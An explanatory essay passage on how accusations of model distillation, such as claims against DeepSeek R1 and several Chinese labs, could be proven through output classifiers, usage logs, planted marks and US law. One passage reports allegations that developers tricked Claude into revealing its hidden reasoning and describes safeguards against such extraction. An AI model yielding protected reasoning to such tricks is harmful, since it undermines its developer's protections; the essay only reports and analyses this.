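The best-known claim of this kind concerns R1. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) worked at Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. For *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, they trained three classifiers of different designs on English texts from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families. The combined test attributes a text to a family only when all three agree. On 200,000 new texts from those families, the classifiers failed to agree on about 1%, and the false positive rate was 0.04%.

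The researchers then gave 13,000 prompts to four models outside those families. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of the texts by Microsoft's phi-4 and all of those by xAI's Grok-1. For Mixtral, they failed to agree on 65% and attributed 26% to OpenAI and 8.8% to Llama. For DeepSeek-R1, they attributed 74.2% to OpenAI and failed to agree on nearly all the rest.

The 74.2% is a share of texts, not the probability that DeepSeek distilled an OpenAI model. The researchers concluded only that the resemblance raised questions about its causes. Tech.co's *Study* went further and presented the result as support for claims of foul play while Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating DeepSeek.

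The 0.04% error rate does not apply to R1, because the researchers measured it only on families that the classifiers had trained on. R1's own family was not an option, so the test could only name another company or abstain. The classifier by Sun and colleagues did include DeepSeek and was nearly always right, so DeepSeek's writing has a recognisable style. Requiring all three classifiers to agree also gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. In that case, all three would wrongly name the same family less than once in ten million texts. The measured rate was thousands of times higher, so they often make the same mistake.

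The test also included only one student with a known teacher, phi-4, and the researchers did not treat it as such. Microsoft's technical report on phi-4 refers to GPT-4 as the model's teacher, yet the classifiers attributed almost none of phi-4's texts to OpenAI. Because the test missed phi-4, its flagging of R1 is hard to interpret. Mixtral's 26% is equally hard to interpret, since nobody has established whether Mixtral learned from OpenAI's text.

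An earlier and even weaker claim came from the detection company Originality.ai in January 2025. Its software recognised 99.3% of 150 DeepSeek texts as AI-written, and the company suggested that DeepSeek's model might be a distilled version of OpenAI's, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Study Finds DeepSeek-Chat AI Content Highly Detectable* (2025). But an AI-text detector is meant to recognise text from any model, so a high score does not point to a particular teacher model.

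Rawat and colleagues later ran a test that placed o1 near the top of the candidates for R1, but neither they nor the Copyleaks researchers could rule out DeepSeek's own explanation.

### How the accused have replied

In material published with the R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning. They said the web pages in their pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from those answers indirectly. This would explain some resemblance in style, but not disguised accounts.

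The companies have mostly not replied in detail to the later charges. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its account. Moonshot denied in July that K3's gains came from distillation. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that month, according to a November 2026 Reuters report.

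The accusers agree that distillation is standard practice. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. Outsiders distil other companies' models too, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini's outputs. Critics also call the accusers hypocritical. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion the year before to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from shadow libraries.

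The hypocrisy charge has no bearing on whether the companies did what Anthropic alleges. The defence that distillation is ordinary makes authorisation the main point in dispute. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, usually through fake accounts. An output test cannot detect any of those features, because a student model trained with permission would show the same signature.

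### What logs leave open

Logs can show that a company collected answers, but usually not that it trained a model on them. According to Anthropic's own report, Alibaba's engineers used Claude to develop internal software, Zhipu used it to grade other models' answers, and Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some answers straight to customers. A count of exchanges may include all of these other uses.

Accusers also need to match the counts to particular models. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026 and alleges that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B in April, so none of the counted exchanges could have been used to train it. Any Claude answers in that model's training data must have been collected earlier.

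Distillation can also go undetected in logs. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. In Anthropic's logs, those conversations would look like traffic from unrelated customers.

Outputs can suggest that a model trained on text like the teacher's, but they can't show who collected the text or whether the collector broke any rules. If Moonshot's service forwards some prompts to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a tester's results will include answers that resemble Claude's because Claude wrote them. Testing a model's released weights avoids this problem.

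The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If logs alone make it 80% likely that a developer trained on the teacher's answers, the odds are 4 to 1. A positive result from DistillDetect would multiply those odds by the 2.6 calculated earlier, raising the probability to 91%, and a negative result would lower it to 63%. Most of the evidence in this calculation comes from the logs, and the calculation assumes that errors in the two kinds of evidence are unrelated.

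An owner could also use the logs to design a stronger test. It could take the answers that the suspect's developer apparently collected, then have the same version of the teacher write new answers to similar prompts under the same settings. If the suspect's loss were clearly lower on the collected answers than on the new ones, a general resemblance to the teacher could not explain the difference, since the teacher wrote both sets. The result would suggest that the suspect was trained on those particular answers, although its developer might have got them from a reseller. The test requires the suspect's token probabilities, and the difference might be very small in a model trained on billions of other tokens.

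Planted marks could also connect a model to the accounts used to distill it. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. An owner could use the same alterations to plant a mark specific to a group of accounts, then look for that mark in later models. The agencies also warn that the Chinese companies check the quality of collected answers for signs of such countermeasures, so the mark would have to be hard to notice.

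### What the fall of 90 to 99% measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, gives early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. It doesn't cover Claude's final answers or measure how closely any rival's model imitates Claude. It can also include only the extraction that Anthropic recognises, so it would miss a distiller who learned to pass for an ordinary customer.

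Anthropic concentrates on reasoning because student models learn more from it. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that in Anthropic's test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic's safeguards include a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. That rate does not measure how often Anthropic accuses the wrong company.

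If the safeguards work, output tests may become somewhat easier for outsiders, because rivals' student models will be trained only on the summaries and answers that any customer can collect.

### Which law would a claim use?

In the United States, the original model's owner could claim that the imitation's developer broke the owner's terms of service, infringed its copyright or took its trade secrets, and each claim needs different proof.

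Breach of terms looks like the simplest claim. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Logs and account identity could establish that the developer accepted the terms and broke the rules on access. To prove a breach of the ban on competing models, the owner would also have to show what the developer did with the answers, and an output test could help with that. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a developer who bought transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the owner's terms. Courts have also sometimes refused to enforce contract terms used as a substitute for copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X Corp.'s claims against Bright Data, a company that copied public posts, partly on that ground.

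Copyright is a poor fit for claims about distillation. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) explains that US copyright requires a human author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If nobody owns copyright in a chatbot's answers, training on them does not infringe copyright. Copyright also protects expression, not methods or functions, and a student model mostly acquires the teacher's methods. A close match in style would therefore not establish infringement, even if a test could measure it perfectly.

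Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The accused developer must have obtained the information by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not ordinary reverse engineering. Answers sold to millions of customers are hard to call secret. However, in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that taking a large part of a database by automated queries could be misappropriation even if anyone could look up each entry.

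Claude's hidden reasoning could provide unusually strong output evidence. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek tricked Claude into rewriting this reasoning in new sessions. A suspect model may resemble Claude's public answers because those are all over the web, but far less of the hidden reasoning is available there. Only Anthropic could run the comparison at full strength, however, and it would have to show the court some of the hidden reasoning so that the other side could check the result.

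### What a court would ask of a statistical test

In a US civil case, the owner has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Expert testimony about an output test would first have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated expressly that the side offering the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met.

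Judges usually assess reliability with the questions the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* in 1993, none of which is decisive on its own. They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, whether it has a known or potential error rate and standards for its use, and whether the field accepts it.

SCOUT and DistillDetect do reasonably well on testing, because researchers have tried both on students with known teachers. They do badly on error rates, which change with the candidate pool and the threshold. An opposing expert could also question the investigator's choice of settings, since the field has no agreed procedure.

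A court does not require an error rate of zero. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, even though one large study suggested it might produce a false match as often as once in 306 cases. The council could estimate that rate because examiners had taken tests with known answers. A kinship test would need the same kind of study on models as large as the suspect model, including some that had never learned from the teacher.

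In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey allowed an FBI agent to point out similarities between disputed letters and a defendant's known writing, but not to conclude that the defendant had written the letters. A judge could treat a style test of model outputs the same way, allowing an expert to show the jury that R1 and OpenAI's models share certain patterns, but not to testify that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

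A keyed watermark would face fewer objections, because its owner can calculate in advance how often a match would occur by chance. Logs should also be easier to admit as evidence, since US courts routinely accept records that a business keeps in its normal work. Linking an IP address to a company may still need an expert.

Simpler output evidence has already appeared in litigation over training data. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* reproduced passages of its articles that GPT-4 had returned almost word for word. A long verbatim passage needs little statistical argument. A model distilled from Claude is more likely to have picked up habits than passages, so its accuser would depend much more on the expert's error rate. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit when Lichtenberg reported its accusations in February. Companies can ban accounts and agencies can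 issue advisories without meeting a court's standard.
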